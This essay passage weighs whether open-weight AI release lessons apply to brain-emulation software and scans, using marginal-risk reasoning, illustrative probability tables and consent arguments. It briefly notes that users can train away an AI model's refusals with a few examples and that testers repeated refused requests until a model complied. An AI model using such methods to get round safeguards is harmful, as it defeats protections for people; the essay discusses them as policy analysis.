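Openness has spread the use of AI. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated 28 cents for DeepSeek's open V4-Pro. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysts' newsletter, that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work. But they judge newer open models capable of much of the programming and other work that made Anthropic rich.

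Releasing a model's weights has been less effective at spreading the ability to build leading models. Seger and colleagues expected this, because few organizations have the necessary chips, data and staff. They also warned that a release can strengthen the company behind it, which can absorb outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its tools. Kapoor and colleagues doubted that open models would reduce concentration among the suppliers of chips and computing. Someone who downloads a free model still has to pay one of these suppliers to run it.

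The companies with the most computing power have stayed ahead, but by less than their spending would suggest. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 scores 148 and GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150. Moonshot trained its model with about an eleventh of the computation that Epoch AI attributes to GPT-5, although Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. The record supports a limited version of the claim that openness disperses power. Users have gained cheap tools and several companies have become serious competitors, but a small business or a university is still far from able to build a leading model.

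Openness may not be the main reason for the short lag, since the followers caught up with companies that kept their weights secret. One way to do this is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Nobody could copy emulation software that way, because a language model trained on an emulation's conversations would only simulate her. If the leader kept the software secret, followers in emulation might therefore take much longer to catch up than AI companies have, and publication would make a bigger difference.

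### What marginal risk measures

A file can be dangerous without its release making the world much more dangerous. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

If a model only repeats facts from a public encyclopedia, withholding it protects nobody. Kapoor and colleagues divide the analysis of the risk added by releasing a model into six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and the likely attacker, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, presents the evidence that the release would add to the risk, estimates how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions. Six of the seven misuse studies they examined omitted part of this analysis. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still fail to compare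 models systematically with what is already available.

The method can lead to opposite conclusions about the same kind of file. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws as low, partly because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. But Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people. Fine-tuning had made these much easier for amateurs to produce, and the models ran on a laptop or even a phone.

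### Applying it to emulation software

Suppose the threat is a criminal group that wants to force copies of an engineer to work. It needs her scan, the emulation software and a data centre. Suppose that its chance of stealing the scan within a year is 10 percent, that its chance of stealing or developing the software is 5 percent, and that its chance of getting the hardware is 10 percent. These figures allow for existing defences, such as the precautions of the scan's custodian. If the three are independent, the existing risk is

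0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.05 percent

Publishing the software raises the group's chance of having it from 5 percent to 100 percent, and the overall risk to 1 percent, so the marginal risk is 0.95 percentage points. If data centre operators then learned to recognize the published program and refused to run it without proof of the scanned person's consent, the chance of getting hardware might fall to 2 percent and the overall risk to 0.2 percent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the chances are independent, which is doubtful because a group that is good at one kind of theft is probably good at others.

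Marginal risk also depends on what others have already released. If one laboratory had published equally good software, later publishers could truthfully say that they had done little harm, because the first release would have caused nearly all of it. Marginal risk is therefore a poor guide for a government that wants to prevent the first release but reviews laboratories one at a time.

### Applying it to a scan

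The table shows the same group's chance of running the engineer, depending on which files are public.

| | Software private | Software public |
|---|---|---|
| Scan private | 0.05% | 1% |
| Scan public | 0.5% | 10% |

Publishing the scan adds 0.45 percentage points to the risk while the software is private, but 9 points, or 20 times as much, once the software is public. A reviewer who approved the scan's release while the software was private would have been right about the risk at the time. But the risk would rise from 0.5 to 10 percent when somebody else published the software, and by then nobody could recall the scan. The 2026 framework makes a similar point about AI models, whose risks can grow after release as users modify them.

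Marginal risk also differs between the people a release could hurt. If the scans of 100 good engineers were already public, one more would hardly help a criminal who needed an engineer, but it would expose the woman in that scan to a risk of captivity that barely existed before. Averaging the risk over society would hide this difference. Fake sexual images are the closest precedent among AI harms, since they also injure a particular person, and each victim's injury is no smaller when there are many other victims.

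### Consent and possible victims

An AI model's weights come from training on text by millions of people and are not any one person's mind. A brain scan is a record of one person, so publishing it requires her consent, and it is hard to consent properly to something irreversible. She might agree when running her scan costs $40,000 an hour and only a few institutions can afford it. Decades later, anyone might be able to run it, and it would be too late for her to refuse. Her copies would have to live with her decision and could not reverse it either.

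A brain scan also contains private information about other people. A doctor remembers her patients, a lawyer remembers her clients, and almost everyone remembers secrets that friends and relatives told them. None of the people remembered would have agreed to publication. A developer can leave private documents out of an AI model's training data, but nobody knows how to remove a secret from a brain scan while leaving the rest of the person intact.

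The debate over open-weight models is mostly about users harming other people with the model. It is disputed whether today's AI models can suffer, but the case is much stronger for an emulation, since it would reproduce the brain processes of a person who could suffer. A user might therefore harm the emulation itself, without doing anything an outsider would notice. Social media platforms can at least remove a fake image made with an open-weight model when someone posts it, but a person who abuses an emulation need never post anything.

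This also weakens the case for running emulations locally. A hospital that runs an AI model privately protects its patients, because no outside company sees their records. With an emulation, which may be a person, the same privacy is partly a danger, because no one else can see how the owner treats it.

### Hardware and altered copies

Many open models run on modest equipment. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics processor were a year or less behind the best models. If an emulation needed 20,000 data-centre chips and that number halved every two years, it would take about 29 years to fit on one chip. AI developers also save hardware by training smaller models to do the same tasks, but a smaller emulation might no longer be the same person.

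An early release of emulation software would therefore give far fewer people a working tool than releasing a typical AI model does. It would also be easier to contain. NTIA noted that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal measures such as takedown requests work. This protection would weaken as hardware became cheaper.

In the meantime, the benefits of publication would go mostly to those who own or can rent a great deal of computing. Bostrom predicted this for AI in general, arguing that if everyone has the algorithms, hardware matters more and influence follows existing wealth and power more closely. He made an exception for a world that has plenty of hardware and lacks only a final insight, where a small group could add that insight to everyone else's published work and take the lead. In emulation, this could happen if neuroscience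 were the last part to mature. Copies would also be cheap from the start in that scenario, and it is the one in which openness would be most likely to help an outsider seize control.

Open models can reduce dependence on a single design because users adapt them in many ways, which Kapoor and colleagues consider a benefit. A published scan would probably have the opposite effect. Users couldn't easily alter it without damaging the mind, so they would all run the same person, with the same blind spots. Publishing the emulation software would allow more variety if many different people had scans and could decide for themselves whether to run them.

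### An emulation's refusal

An emulation could refuse to help with an attack because she thought it was wrong. Copies of her file would keep this safeguard even when run by people the developer could not ban. It would also be harder to remove than an AI model's refusals, which a user can train away with a few examples, because nobody knows which of an emulation's synapses to change. A developer could strengthen the safeguard by publishing only scans of volunteers with a long record of honesty.

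But a captor could restart her and try a new approach each time, as with any stolen copy. Suppose each approach has an independent 2 percent chance of persuading her. The chance that at least one of 100 approaches succeeds is

1 − 0.98^100

or about 87 percent. AISI's testers used the same basic method when they repeated a request that a model had refused. The main difference today is cost, since a hundred one-hour attempts would come to $4 million. And some people might refuse every time, since one person's answers to similar pressures are not really independent.

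I think an emulation's conscience is useful protection for other people but a poor reason to publish her scan. The protection depends on her refusing to do harm, and refusing exposes her to coercion, which would itself be a serious wrong. As far as anyone can tell, refusing does not harm an AI model, but a person who refuses may suffer for it.

### Which lessons carry over

Because nobody can undo a release, it makes sense to start with a small one. Seger and colleagues suggest releasing a model in stages, or letting vetted groups download it with a unique fingerprint in each copy so that a leak can be traced. This would suit emulation software well, since a developer could give it to several governments and research institutes at once, creating the early rivals that the capture argument requires. Meta's experience suggests that such a limit might not last, so the developer should do this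 only if a leak would be tolerable.

Brain scans would be better handled like closed AI services, whose customers never hold the weights. A custodian could let clients hire a running emulation without giving them the file she runs from. The custodian could then see how clients treated her, and she could report abuse. But Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that closed systems are safe, and the custodian would have great power over the emulation. She would therefore need outside inspectors and the right to move to another host.

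Rules for the leading company are not enough if a follower publishes similar files a few months later. The White House framework has this gap, which would be just as serious in an agreement on emulation that covered only the first country to succeed. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to strengthen their own systems before others get similar capabilities. A leader in emulation could use its lead to help custodians secure their scans and to agree on rules with data centres. A few months would be far too short to rebuild insecure hardware, so that work would have to start earlier.

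Animal research might provide the early evidence that NTIA found lacking for AI. If a laboratory tried to keep mouse emulation software secret and it leaked within months, the human version should not be expected to stay secret longer. That warning would give governments time to protect human scans before software could run them. Seger and colleagues argue that the decision to release a powerful AI model is too important to leave to private laboratories. Their argument is stronger for emulation, because a laboratory that published the software would also increase the risk to everyone whose scan had already leaked.
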